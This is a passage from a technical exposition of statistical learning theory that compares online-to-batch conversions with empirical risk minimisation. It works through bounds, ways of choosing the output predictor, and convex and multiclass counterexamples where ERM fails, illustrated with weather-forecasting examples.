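Suppose the service has 20,000 days of data and sets δ = 0.05. Hedge's regret adds 0.013 to the bound on excess risk, and the two deviation terms add 0.019, for a total of 0.032. The finite-class bound for ERM is 0.033.

This near tie makes the conversion look slightly better against ERM than it is. Using the single-rule inequality for h⋆ in the ERM proof as well reduces the ERM bound to 0.026. Kakade, in *Online to Batch Conversions*, puts the deviations of hₜ and h⋆ into a single martingale. With the sharp form of Azuma–Hoeffding, this reduces the conversion bound to 0.030, which is still above 0.026.

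So for a finite class, the conversion does not reduce the number of examples that these proofs require, but it comes within a modest constant factor of ERM. As N grows with n and δ fixed, the leading term in both tightened bounds is √(ln N/(2n)). The online route looked better in *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997), which applied an expert-weighting algorithm to agnostic learning and improved by constant factors on some of the more general bounds that Vapnik and Michel Talagrand had proved for ERM.

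The conversion has a practical advantage that these totals leave out. The first half of the high-probability proof involves neither regret nor H. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/n) Σ L(hₜ) ≤ (learner's average loss) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The learner's average loss works as a test score because each hypothesis was tested on an example that had played no part in producing it. Hsu describes this technique, progressive validation, and credits it to Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and John Langford. If Hedge's average loss over the 20,000 days was 0.22, the service can be 95% confident that the average risk of its hypotheses is below 0.229, without setting aside any days for testing. If ERM's rule had a training error of 0.22, the union bound would limit its risk to 0.236, and that limit would rise with the number of rules.

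### Which predictor to output

The theorem bounds the average risk of n hypotheses, but the service needs one predictor. The theorem gives no guarantee for the last hypothesis, even though the learner has used the most data by then. A learner could follow Hedge for n − 1 rounds and then use a hypothesis that is always wrong. This would raise its regret by at most 1, but its last hypothesis would have risk 1.

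The service can use a random mixture of its hypotheses. For each new x, it draws t at random from 1 to n and forecasts with hₜ. The risk of this randomised predictor is exactly the average risk, whatever the loss function, so the high-probability bound applies to it directly. However, the service may have to store all n hypotheses, and it can give different forecasts on two mornings with identical measurements.

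The service could instead draw t once and keep using that hypothesis. The bound then holds only on average over the draw. If all the hypotheses belong to H, none has negative excess risk, so by Markov's inequality the chance of drawing one with more than ten times the average excess risk is at most 1 in 10. This is a weak guarantee when the average is 0.032, because ten times that is 0.32.

**The average.** If the loss is a convex function of the forecast, the service can average the forecasts of the n hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses predict 4 mm and 10 mm of rain, and 8 mm falls. Their absolute errors are 4 and 2, which average 3, but the averaged forecast of 7 mm is off by only 1. Jensen's inequality guarantees that for a convex loss the averaged forecast never does worse than the hypotheses do on average, so

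L(h̄) ≤ (1/n) Σ L(hₜ), where h̄ = (1/n) Σ hₜ.

For gradient descent, the learner averages the vectors w₁, …, wₙ, which it can do by keeping a running total instead of storing them all. The average has length at most B, so it belongs to the class. Its expected excess risk is at most BL/√n, which is the regret bound BL√n divided by n.

For Hedge on yes/no outcomes, the loss |p − y| is linear in p between 0 and 1, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality. The service can average each rule's share over the n rounds and set its forecast p to the total average share of the rules that predict rain. This forecast has the same risk as the random mixture and requires storing only 1,000 numbers.

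A majority vote gives a yes or no without a random draw, but its risk can be up to twice the hypotheses' average risk. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses are wrong, so the vote's loss on any example is at most twice their average loss. Dekel and Singer give this argument in *Data-Driven Online to Batch Conversions*, along with those for the average and the mixture.

The vote's risk can be almost twice the average risk of the hypotheses. Suppose that just over half of the hypotheses are wrong on 40% of days, and none is wrong on the other days. Their average risk is just over 20%, but the vote is wrong on 40% of days. In the realisable case the doubling is harmless, since it turns ε into 2ε. In the agnostic case, the vote's risk can be as high as 2·L(h⋆) + 2ε, so if the best rule errs on 20% of days, the bound allows the vote to err on 40% however large the sample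 is. The vote therefore loses the agnostic guarantee. It may still do well in practice, because when the hypotheses err on different days, the majority can still be right.

At least one of the n hypotheses has risk no higher than the average, so the service can try to select it. In *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, Littlestone (1989) does this with a separate testing phase after the online run. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile showed in the 2001 conference version of their paper that separate test data are unnecessary, because the examples from round t onwards were not used to produce hₜ. They score each hypothesis by its average loss on those examples plus a penalty, and output the one with the lowest score.

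The penalty for a hypothesis with m examples left to test it is of order √(ln(n/δ)/m). It is large for the latest hypotheses, which could look good by luck on the few examples left. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the selected hypothesis is at most the learner's average loss plus a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/n). Combined with sublinear regret, this gives an agnostic PAC learner. The proof uses a union bound over the n hypotheses that the learner produced rather than over H, so it works even if H is infinite. The proof also applies to the 0–1 loss without random forecasts at prediction time. If every hₜ belongs to H, so does the selected hypothesis.

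### The earlier version for mistake bounds

The conversion began with learners that make a limited number of mistakes. Stephen Gallant's pocket method (1986) kept the hypothesis that survived the most rounds before the learner changed it. Chan (2021), in *Online to PAC conversion*, proves a guarantee for a version of this idea in the realisable case. The learner makes at most M mistakes on any sequence and changes its hypothesis only after a mistake. It receives examples until one hypothesis is right (1/ε)·ln(M/δ) times in a row, then outputs that hypothesis. A hypothesis with risk above ε is right that many times in a row with probability at most δ/M, and a union bound over the hypotheses gives the PAC guarantee with (M + 1)/ε · ln(M/δ) examples.

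For the rain rules, a learner can discard each rule after its first mistake and predict with the majority of the rest. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules are wrong too and are discarded, so if one of the 1,000 rules is perfect, the learner makes at most nine mistakes. With ε = δ = 0.05, Chan's bound then requires about 1,040 days, compared with 199 for ERM. Littlestone's testing phase removes the ln M factor, which reduces the requirement to the order of (M + ln(1/δ))/ε.

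*On Weak Learning* (Helmbold and Warmuth, 1992) bounds the expected error without any testing. A learner run on n examples produces n + 1 hypotheses, including the one after the last example, and one of these is chosen uniformly at random to predict on a new example. Because the examples are i.i.d., each hypothesis is as likely to err on the new example as on the next example in the sequence. The chance of an error is therefore the expected number of mistakes in n + 1 rounds divided by n + 1, which is at most M/(n + 1). After 199 days, the learner with at most nine mistakes has an expected error of at most 9/200, or 4.5%.

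*Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) applied this to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's algorithm from the 1950s. With labels +1 and −1, the perceptron predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ and adds yx to w after each mistake. If the vectors x have length at most R and some unit vector u satisfies y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ on every example, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes in any number of dimensions. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes, so after 9,999 examples the expected error of the random hypothesis is at most 1%.

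Freund and Schapire preferred a vote, in which each vector's weight is the number of rounds it was in use. Voting "runs the risk of doubling" the error, here to 2%, but they accepted that risk because voting can also reduce the error considerably. On images of handwritten digits, their voted perceptron came close to the accuracy of support vector machines, the leading method of the time, with much less computation. Its accuracy also kept improving when they ran it over the same data repeatedly, and they had "no theoretical explanation" for this. The conversion proof covers only the first pass, because on the second pass hₜ already depends on the example used to test it, so step 1 fails.

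Among these results, the bounds that needed no test set limited only the expected risk. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile used the martingale argument above to prove high-probability bounds for any online learner and any bounded loss. The earlier results also relied on mistake bounds, which suit problems where some hypothesis is perfect or nearly so. Regret bounds apply more widely because they compare the learner with the best hypothesis, however often that hypothesis errs. *Improved risk tail bounds for on-line algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, 2005) later sharpened the bound for selected hypotheses, again without uniform convergence.

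### Giving better hypotheses more weight

The plain average and the random mixture give h₁ the same weight as hₙ, although the learner chose h₁ before seeing any data. Dekel and Singer instead drop early hypotheses, choosing the starting round that minimises the average loss of the remaining hypotheses plus C/√k, where k is the number that remain and C is a constant. The second term prevents the method from relying on a few lucky rounds. They report that, on four datasets of letters, digits and spoken letters, this method and two related ones consistently outperformed the conversions that ignore the losses.

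Such a method can also do worse than uniform weights when the losses are misleading. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) gives a reweighting that is never worse in expectation than choosing a hypothesis uniformly at random. In the simplest case, two fixed hypotheses are right with probabilities a and b, and each is tested on its own fresh example. If only one is right, it is chosen. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. The chosen hypothesis is then right with probability (a + b)/2 + (a − b)²/2. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, this is 0.72, compared with 0.70 for a coin toss alone.

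To apply the idea to online learning, the method splits the run in half. It tests each hypothesis from the first half on one example from the second half, which the hypothesis cannot have depended on. With the 0–1 loss, it then picks at random among the first-half hypotheses that passed their test, or among all first-half hypotheses if none passed. For other losses between 0 and 1, a hypothesis passes with probability 1 minus its loss on the test example. The final predictor is the hypothesis picked this way with probability 1/2, and otherwise a uniformly random hypothesis from the second half.

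More accurate hypotheses are more likely to pass, so the procedure selects each hypothesis with probability roughly proportional to its accuracy (1 minus its risk). If the first-half accuracies have mean μ and variance σ², the selected hypothesis has an expected accuracy of about μ + σ²/μ when there are many hypotheses and μ is not tiny. The final predictor uses this procedure only half of the time, so it gains half of σ²/μ.

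The gain is substantial only if the hypotheses differ a lot. If half of the hypotheses from the first half are right on 50% of days and the rest on 80%, the final predictor gains about 1.7 percentage points. If the figures are 78% and 80%, it gains less than 0.01 points. When all the hypotheses are equally good, as in the standard worst-case examples for convex optimisation, the gain is zero.

The method uses the second-half examples twice, to continue the online run and to test the earlier hypotheses. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that some such reuse is necessary in general. Even with two rounds, no weighting based only on losses from the online run can guarantee doing at least as well as uniform weights, because h₂ may depend on what happened in round 1. If h₁ loses weight for a mistake, the learner may have reacted to that same mistake by switching to an h₂ that is worse than h₁.

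## Where does minimising training error fail while the online route works?

The fundamental theorem implies that the conversion cannot beat ERM by more than a constant factor on yes/no predictors in the worst case. Researchers have found larger gaps outside the theorem's scope, in classification with a huge number of labels and in stochastic convex optimisation, where the learner picks a bounded vector w and each example's loss is a convex, Lipschitz function of w.

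Several hypotheses can tie for the lowest training error, and ERM may output any of them. If only some of them are bad, a better tie-breaking rule fixes the problem. If there is only one minimiser and it is bad, tie-breaking cannot help, but stopping slightly short of the minimum still might. If every hypothesis with training error close to the minimum is bad, stopping short does not help either.

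### Classification with very many labels

Suppose a register covers 1,000 postcodes, some of which form a flood zone A. It labels each postcode outside the zone with a star and each postcode inside it with the complete list of postcodes in A. A learner sees the labels for a random sample of postcodes and has to predict the rest. The hypothesis h_A assigns these labels, and the hypothesis class contains h_A for every set A of postcodes, including the empty set. This class comes from *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013).

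An online learner can answer with a star until its first mistake, which reveals the whole list A. It uses h_A from then on, so it errs at most once, however many postcodes there are. The conversion for mistake bounds then gives an expected error of at most 1/(n + 1) after n examples.

Suppose that there is no flood zone, so the correct answer is always a star. After 60 examples, the correct hypothesis fits the sample perfectly, but so does h_B, where B is the set of all postcodes not in the sample. On each of the remaining 940 or more postcodes, h_B wrongly outputs the list B. An ERM that returns h_B has zero training error, but if all postcodes are equally likely, its risk is at least 94%. Daniely and colleagues also consider an infinite set of points, where one ERM learns the class and another fails however many examples it receives.

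The ERM that succeeds uses only lists that have appeared in the sample. If the sample contains only stars, it predicts a star everywhere. This rule has risk above ε only if the zone has probability above ε and no example falls in it, so (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.05 this is 60 examples, whatever the number of postcodes. The online learner's current hypothesis is always the one this ERM would choose, so in this example the only problem with ERM is how it breaks ties.

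The register may also contain errors, which makes the problem agnostic. Daniely and colleagues prove a regret bound for multiclass problems, but it grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1 labels here. For this class, Hedge can avoid that dependence by using n + 1 experts. One expert always answers with a star. For each round s, another expert answers with a star up to and including round s, then treats the label from round s as the true list.

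For any h_A, one of these experts makes at most one more mistake than h_A. If h_A never gives a correct list, the expert that always answers with a star does at least as well. Otherwise, let s be the first round in which h_A gives a correct list. The expert for round s does at least as well as h_A before that round, errs in that round, and agrees with h_A afterwards. The regret against the best h_A is therefore at most 1 + √(n ln(n + 1)/2), or about 216 over 10,000 rounds. The conversion turns this online learner into an agnostic PAC learner.

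Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, kept only the sets that contain half of the points. This removes the hypothesis that always answers with a star, so better tie-breaking can no longer select it. Suppose the zone is a random 500 of 1,000 postcodes, and all the examples come from outside it. After 60 examples, at most 60 postcodes are known to be outside the zone, but a proper learner must still name 500 as inside. On average, at least 46% of those choices are wrong, so the learner mispredicts at least 46% of the postcodes outside the zone. This holds for every proper learner, including every ERM and approximate ERM. The online learner still errs at most once, because it may answer with a star everywhere even though no hypothesis in the class does. However, the online learner is still an ERM for the original, larger class, so the example shows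 a failure of ERM over the restricted class, not of fitting the data in general.

These gaps require very many labels. Daniely and colleagues show that with k labels, the numbers of examples that two ERMs need in the agnostic case differ by at most a factor of order ln k, which is small for the ten digits. The labels must also carry information about the hypothesis, as the list A does. If the class stays the same under every renaming of the labels, all ERMs need the same number of examples up to logarithmic factors. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the effect also occurs for the linear multiclass classifiers used in practice, where some ERMs need more examples than necessary by a factor that depends on the number of labels.

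### A convex problem with missing readings

Suppose a weather station has d instruments, and the service wants a single vector w of typical readings, of length at most 1. Each day's example consists of a vector x of true readings and a vector α that records which instruments worked, with αᵢ = 1 if instrument i worked and αᵢ = 0 if it did not. The loss is the distance between w and x, counting only the instruments that worked:

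f(w; x, α) = ‖α∗(w − x)‖ = √(Σ αᵢ²(wᵢ − xᵢ)²),

where ∗ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. This loss is convex in w and 1-Lipschitz. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues introduced the problem in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009).

In the simplest case, the true readings are always zero and each instrument works with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The learner does not know this. The loss is the length of the part of w belonging to the working instruments, so w = 0 has zero risk.

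Let there be n examples and d = 2ⁿ instruments. A given instrument fails on all n days with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that every instrument works at least once is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2ⁿ, which is less than 1/e, or about 0.37. So with probability above 0.63, some instrument j never works. (The calculation is nearly the same as for the 1,000 coin-flipping rules.)

Let e_j be the vector with 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere. Its loss is zero on every training example, so no vector has a lower training error and an ERM may output it. But on a new day instrument j works with probability 1/2, in which case its loss is 1. The risk of e_j is therefore 1/2, while the minimum risk is zero.

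Online gradient descent avoids this vector. It starts at w = 0. On a day when instrument j does not work, changing wⱼ has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero in that coordinate and the step leaves wⱼ unchanged. If the vector becomes too long, the algorithm shortens it by multiplying every coordinate by the same number, so a zero coordinate stays zero. Therefore, if instrument j never works during the run, wⱼ stays at zero.

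The learner does well here partly because it starts at the best vector, but its guarantee does not depend on that. If instrument 1 always read 1 and the others read 0, the learner would raise w₁ on days when instrument 1 worked and leave the other coordinates at zero. For any distribution of x and α, the regret bound BL√n with B = L = 1 limits the expected excess risk of the averaged vector to 1/√n. For 10,000 examples this is 0.01, even if the station has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ instruments.

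With infinitely many instruments, any finite sample almost surely contains no example in which some instrument works, so a single distribution makes the bad ERM fail at every sample size. With a fixed number d of instruments, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that uniform convergence holds, with an error of order √(d/n) up to logarithmic factors. ERM therefore succeeds with enough examples, but the number this bound requires grows with d.

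### A problem with only one minimiser

In the problem with missing readings, w = 0 also has zero training error, so a defender of ERM could blame tie-breaking again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add a small term to the loss in the version with infinitely many instruments:

0.01 · Σ 2⁻ⁱ(wᵢ − 1)².

This term pulls every coordinate gently towards 1, with less force for later coordinates. It also makes the loss strictly convex, so there is exactly one vector with the lowest training error. Call it ŵ. The proof that ŵ is bad does not need to find it:

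1. Some instrument j almost surely never works. In that coordinate only the new term matters, so without the limit on length the best value of wⱼ would be exactly 1.
2. The unconstrained minimiser therefore has length at least 1. By convexity, the minimiser within the unit ball must lie on its surface, so ‖ŵ‖ = 1.
3. On a fresh example, the original part of the loss is the square root of Σ αᵢŵᵢ². This sum lies between 0 and 1, so its square root is at least as large as the sum itself. The expected value of the sum is ‖ŵ‖²/2 = 1/2, because each instrument works half of the time.

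So the risk of the only minimiser is at least 1/2, however large the sample, while w = 0 has a risk of 0.01. The new loss has a Lipschitz constant below 1.03, so after 10,000 examples the averaged vector from online gradient descent has an expected risk of at most about 0.02.

But the failure depends on minimising the training error to extreme precision. With ten examples, the first instrument that works in none of them has a median position of about 710, where the pull towards 1 is multiplied by 2⁻⁷¹⁰. In about half of all samples, the training error of w = 0 is within 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ of the minimum. Ordinary computation would not detect this difference, so an approximate ERM could output w = 0 and do well. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, point out this weakness and note that the construction also needs a number of dimensions exponential in n.

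### How many dimensions the failure needs

In the problem with missing readings, ERM fails because a sample of n examples is likely to miss one of 2ⁿ directions. These directions are at right angles to each other, so they take up 2ⁿ dimensions. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) uses directions that are only roughly at right angles, which fit into far fewer dimensions. A space of dimension d contains at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. So 6n dimensions are enough for 2ⁿ directions, which for 100 examples means 600 dimensions instead of about 10³⁰.

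Each example in Feldman's problem is a random set V of these directions, which contains each direction with probability 1/2. The loss is

f(w; V) = max{1/2, the largest ⟨u, w⟩ over all u in V}.

At w = 0 the loss is always 1/2, the lowest possible value. At one of the directions, w = u, the loss is 1 if V contains u and 1/2 otherwise, since the other directions have inner products of at most 1/2 with u. If n is at most d/6, with probability above 1/2 some direction belongs to none of the sampled sets. This direction has the lowest possible training error, 1/2, but its risk is 3/4. Online gradient descent stays at w = 0 because the loss is flat there.

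Feldman gives several variants of the counterexample that rule out easy fixes. ERM still fails if the losses are smooth, although the excess risk in that proof falls from 1/4 to 1/128. It also fails if the losses can be evaluated in time proportional to d, or if training uses a common form of regularisation that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates.

If the losses lie between 0 and 1 but can be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail even in two dimensions. Feldman spaces directions evenly around a circle and uses losses that are zero except in a thin sliver near each direction in V, where they rise to 1. The slivers can be thin enough to fit any number of directions on the circle, so no sample size is enough for ERM. The bound BL/√n does not help because L is unlimited. But Feldman notes that an online algorithm by Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan, combined with the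 standard conversion, learns such problems from about 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

For Lipschitz losses, with B = L = 1, Feldman showed that uniform convergence requires on the order of d/ε² examples, and that some ERM requires on the order of d/ε. At the time, the best upper bound for ERM was the one from uniform convergence. *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) closed the gap by proving that every ERM succeeds with d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Equivalently, the worst ERM has an excess risk of order d/n + 1/√n. The result also covers approximate ERMs whose training error is within ε of the lowest.

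For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, online gradient descent needs 10,000 examples, the worst ERM needs about a million, and uniform convergence needs 100 million. So in convex problems ERM can need far more data than the online route, but it still needs far less than uniform convergence requires.

The proof by Carmon and colleagues compares each example's loss with its tangent at the best vector w⋆. By convexity, the loss never lies below the tangent. If w⋆ is inside the ball, the risk has zero slope there, so the expected gap between loss and tangent at any w equals the excess risk of w. A w with high excess risk can have low training error only if the average gap or the average tangent at w is far below its expectation on the sample. The tangents are linear in w, so their average stays within order 1/√n of its expectation in any dimension.

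The gaps are never negative, which makes a small expected value easier to detect. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 − ε from one with probability 1/2 + ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, but distinguishing probabilities of ε and 2ε takes only about 1/ε. This is why the term involving d is d/ε rather than d/ε².

### When every near-minimiser fails

Feldman's problem still has a good minimiser at w = 0. He asked whether the bad minimiser could be the only one in a similar number of dimensions, and whether its training error could be noticeably lower than that of every good vector. In February 2026, Burla and Livni proved that both are possible. For every n, they construct a convex problem in 6n dimensions. With probability at least 1/2, every vector whose training error is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant. For 10,000 examples, n^(−3/2)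 is one millionth, a far more realistic precision than 2⁻⁷⁰⁰.

Burla and Livni explain why adding a random linear term to each loss in Feldman's problem does not tilt the minimum from zero towards a bad direction. Which direction is bad depends on the sample, but the noise has to be chosen in advance. Linear losses also have uniform convergence in any dimension, so the average noise cannot line up with a direction just because the sample happened to miss it.

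They instead split w into a "message" part and a "code" part. There are 2n possible examples, all equally likely, so a sample of n misses at least half of them. The loss combines three main terms:

- A linear term pushes the message part towards a vector that records which examples are in the sample.
- A version of Feldman's loss acts on the code part. For every possible record, some code direction has low loss on the recorded examples and high loss on all the others.
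- A convex "link" term rewards the code part for moving in the direction that matches the message.

Minimising the training error therefore records the sample in w and then moves the code part to a point that suits exactly those examples. A fresh example is missing from the sample with probability at least 1/2, and the loss on it is then high. Two further terms penalise long vectors and make the minimiser unique.

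One pass of online gradient descent does not get that far. Feldman's loss is flat near zero, so it does not move the code part. The link term's gradient in the code part is at most of order n^(−3/2). Over n steps with a learning rate of order 1/√n, it moves the code part a distance of at most order 1/n, whereas the length of the minimiser's code part does not shrink with n. The guarantee of order 1/√n holds here, as it does for every convex problem.

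The fixed constant is small, however. The excess risk that Burla and Livni guarantee for 1-Lipschitz losses is below 0.006, and 1/√n falls below this only after about 28,000 examples. They stress that the theorem concerns one specially built problem for each n and does not imply that ERM fails on typical convex problems. The theorem does not conflict with the upper bound of Carmon and colleagues, because these problems have d/n = 6, which makes that bound too large to guarantee anything.

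In every convex problem, some vector whose training error is within order n^(−1/2) of the minimum generalises, so the theorem does not rule out every approximate ERM. For tolerances between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), it is not known whether there are problems in which every vector within the tolerance fails to generalise. The 2009 paper had already attributed the success of gradient descent to regularisation rather than to online learning as such.

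### Why the older theorems still hold

The fundamental theorem concerns only yes/no labels and the 0–1 loss. If uniform convergence fails in that setting, a sample can leave the learner with no safe answer on the unseen points. In the flood register, however, a star is a safe answer because the learner immediately learns the whole list if the star is wrong. In the problem with missing readings, leaving an unseen coordinate at zero is similarly safe, although other values fit the sample equally well.

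A similar equivalence between learnability and uniform convergence holds for regression with the squared loss. The convex counterexamples do not contradict this result either, because they do not involve predicting a label y from a measurement x. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that convex prediction problems have a more restricted form. For the loss to be convex in w whether the forecast is too high or too low, the forecast must usually be both convex and concave in w, and therefore linear, like the rainfall forecast ⟨w, x⟩. For such problems, uniform convergence holds at a rate of order 1/√n in any dimension, so ERM predicts rainfall about as well as online gradient descent.

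Vapnik proved a more general theorem about when ERM is consistent, meaning that its risk converges to the lowest risk in the class. The theorem applies to any bounded loss and seems harder to reconcile with these examples. Vapnik knew that ERM can be consistent for trivial reasons. This happens if a class, however complex, contains one hypothesis whose loss is lower than that of all the others on every possible example. ERM will always choose that hypothesis, whether or not the training errors of the others are close to their risks.

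To exclude such cases, Vapnik defined strict consistency. It requires that, for every number c, the lowest training error among hypotheses with risk at least c converges to the lowest risk among them. Vapnik proved that strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, which means that once the sample is large, no hypothesis in the class has a training error far below its risk.

This theorem is about ERM, so another method could still succeed where ERM fails. In the problem with infinitely many instruments, both of Vapnik's conditions fail, as the theorem requires. If we discard all vectors with risk below 1/2, e_j remains and has zero training error.

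In another problem, ERM succeeds without uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add ‖w‖²/4 to the loss for missing readings and prove that the risk of the ERM then converges to the minimum. If instrument j never works, e_j has a training error of 1/4 and a risk of 3/4, so uniform convergence still fails at every sample size.

ERM is consistent here but not strictly consistent. When c = 0.1, the vector 0.2·e_j has risk 0.11 but a training error of only 0.01. Strict consistency requires that, after we discard every hypothesis with risk below 0.1, the lowest training error among the rest approaches at least 0.1. Since 0.2·e_j is not discarded, that minimum stays at or below 0.01. The true readings could be anything, so no single hypothesis is best on every possible example, and the problem is therefore not trivial in the sense that Vapnik wanted to exclude. ERM still succeeds because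 the training error of 0.2·e_j, although far below its risk, is higher than that of w = 0.

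## Is the online learner minimising training error in disguise?

In the convex counterexamples, the online learner succeeds where ERM fails, perhaps only because it minimises training error more cautiously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested this explanation in the 2009 paper that introduced the problem with missing readings. They proved that ERM with a penalty on long vectors learns every convex problem with bounded vectors and Lipschitz losses. They argued that online gradient descent implicitly applies much the same penalty.

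### Regularised ERM and stability

Regularised ERM outputs

ŵ = the w of length at most B that minimises L̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the number λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. In the version of the missing-readings problem with a single bad minimiser, the penalty opposes the minute pull towards 1. If instrument j never worked, the two forces balance at wⱼ ≈ 0.02·2⁻ʲ/λ. With n examples, the first such j is usually of order 2ⁿ, so wⱼ is practically zero.

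The general proof measures stability, which is how little the output changes when one training example is replaced. The argument goes back to Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff (2002).

1. Replace example i with a fresh draw from D. Let v be the new output and r its distance from ŵ. The old and new objectives differ in one example, which has weight 1/n. Since v is the best vector for the new objective, it can be worse than ŵ on the old one by at most 2Lr/n.
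2. The penalty makes the old objective curve upwards, so at distance r from its minimum it is higher by at least (λ/2)r².
3. Together these give r ≤ 4L/(λn). By the Lipschitz condition, the replacement changes the loss on any example by at most 4L²/(λn).
4. The original example i is new to v. Since v and ŵ come from samples with the same distribution, the expected loss of v on example i equals the expected risk of ŵ. By step 3, the expected loss of ŵ on example i is within 4L²/(λn) of that. Averaging over i gives the same limit for the expected generalisation gap.
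5. Let w⋆ be the vector with the lowest risk. Since ŵ minimises the penalised error, its training error is at most L̂(w⋆) + λB²/2.

The expected excess risk is therefore at most λB²/2 + 4L²/(λn). The best choice of λ makes this about 2.83·BL/√n. With B = L = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.028, compared with 0.01 for the averaged vector from online gradient descent. The two methods have the same rate, and the difference in constants comes partly from a loose step in this proof. The online guarantee is also better at high confidence, because it grows with ln(1/δ), whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could only prove a bound for regularised ERM that grows with 1/δ. They suspected that a better proof would remove this difference.

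In the problem with missing readings, uniform convergence fails under any positive limit on the vectors' length, however small. The penalty therefore cannot be justified in the usual way, as confining the learner to a small class with uniform convergence. A strict limit on length cannot replace the penalty either. If all the true readings are zero, the limit has to shrink towards zero as the sample grows, because ERM may otherwise use the whole permitted length on an instrument that never worked. If instrument 1 always reads 1, the limit has to approach 1. The penalty handles both cases without the learner knowing which one it faces.

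One online learner, follow the regularised leader, solves a penalised problem of this kind in every round. Shalev-Shwartz had also shown in his thesis that gradient descent approximately solves a transformed version of the regularised ERM problem. The 2009 paper concludes, "The key, then, seems to be regularization". The same researchers' 2010 paper adds that the online algorithm "still uses the same mechanisms of regularization and stability".

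This reading has a gap, because the version of follow the regularised leader that coincides with gradient descent replaces each past loss with its tangent at the vector in use when the example arrived. As the learner updates its vector, its loss on an old example can therefore rise while the tangent's value does not.

### Can some other penalty explain it?

Implicit regularisation is the idea that an algorithm without a penalty behaves as if it had one. This is trivially true of any algorithm if the penalty can depend on the sample, because one can then invent a penalty that is lowest at whatever the algorithm outputs. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) make this point in *SGD* and therefore require that the penalty be fixed before the sample arrives.

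Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, showed that no such penalty describes gradient descent on all convex problems. Their basic example has two coordinates and a single loss function, which is zero on the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0 and rises with a skewed measure of distance from it. Gradient descent starts at the origin, and the nearest point with zero loss is (0, 1). But the skew moves w sideways as well as upward, and with very small steps gradient descent ends near (0.19, 1). If the loss is instead the ordinary squared distance to the whole line of points (a, 1), gradient descent ends at (0, 1).

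Both endpoints and all the points between them have zero loss in both problems. A penalty that explained both choices would have to be equal at the two endpoints and no lower in between. The squared distance from any centre does not meet this condition, because it is always lower between two points where it is equal. Dauber and colleagues extend the argument by showing that for nearly every penalty there is a convex problem in which some other vector has a strictly lower penalty than the output of gradient descent and no higher training error.

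They also considered penalties that may depend on the distribution but not on the sample. They found a convex problem in which, for every such penalty, a very large set of vectors has training error and penalty no higher than those of the algorithm's output. The set is so large that choosing from it arbitrarily could lead to overfitting on some other convex problem, so a penalty alone would not explain why the output generalises.

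Kale and colleagues were not satisfied with these results. Gradient descent can miss the lowest penalty by a vanishingly small amount, so it might still be approximately a regularised ERM. Regularised ERM also works well on all of these problems.

Regularised ERM can fail on a variant of the problem with missing readings. In this variant, the true readings are always 1 for the first instrument and 0 for the rest, and the sign of the loss is reversed on a random 40% of days. The average loss is 0.2 times what it was, so it is still convex and lowest at the true readings. In a sample of n days with more than 2ⁿ instruments, there is a good chance that some instrument worked on every reversed day and on no ordinary day. Giving w a large value in that instrument's coordinate makes the training error very low. A squared-length penalty strong enough to prevent this would also pull w away from the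 true readings. Kale and colleagues prove that for every penalty fixed in advance, there is a problem of this kind on which regularised ERM has constant excess risk, even if the learner chooses the penalty's weight λ after seeing the sample.

Gradient descent still has excess risk of order 1/√n on such problems. Its regret proof bounds the sum of ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ whether or not the individual losses are convex. Because example t is fresh, the expected value of gₜ is the slope of the risk at wₜ, so only the risk needs to satisfy the tangent inequality. This result does not affect the 2009 claim, which concerned losses that are each convex, where the squared-length penalty always works.

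### Benign underfitting

Koren, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, returned to losses that are each convex and asked how well one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is online gradient descent run once over an i.i.d. sample, fits that sample. Nearly all known methods of proving that a learner has low risk show that its training error is low and its generalisation gap is small. Koren and colleagues constructed a problem in which SGD has excess risk of order 1/√n, but its training error stays a constant above the minimum and its generalisation gap is also constant. They call this benign underfitting because SGD fits the training data badly without doing worse on new data.

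The construction again starts from the missing-readings loss, with all true readings at zero, but this time each instrument works very rarely, say with probability 1/(4n²) on any day. On a fresh day almost none of w counts towards the loss, so the risk is close to zero for every vector in the unit ball. A second term in the loss steers the learner.

1. There are so many instruments that in every round t, some of them happen to have worked on all t − 1 earlier days.
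2. The second term's gradients record these instruments in a set of spare coordinates of w. The vector itself thus carries information about past examples.
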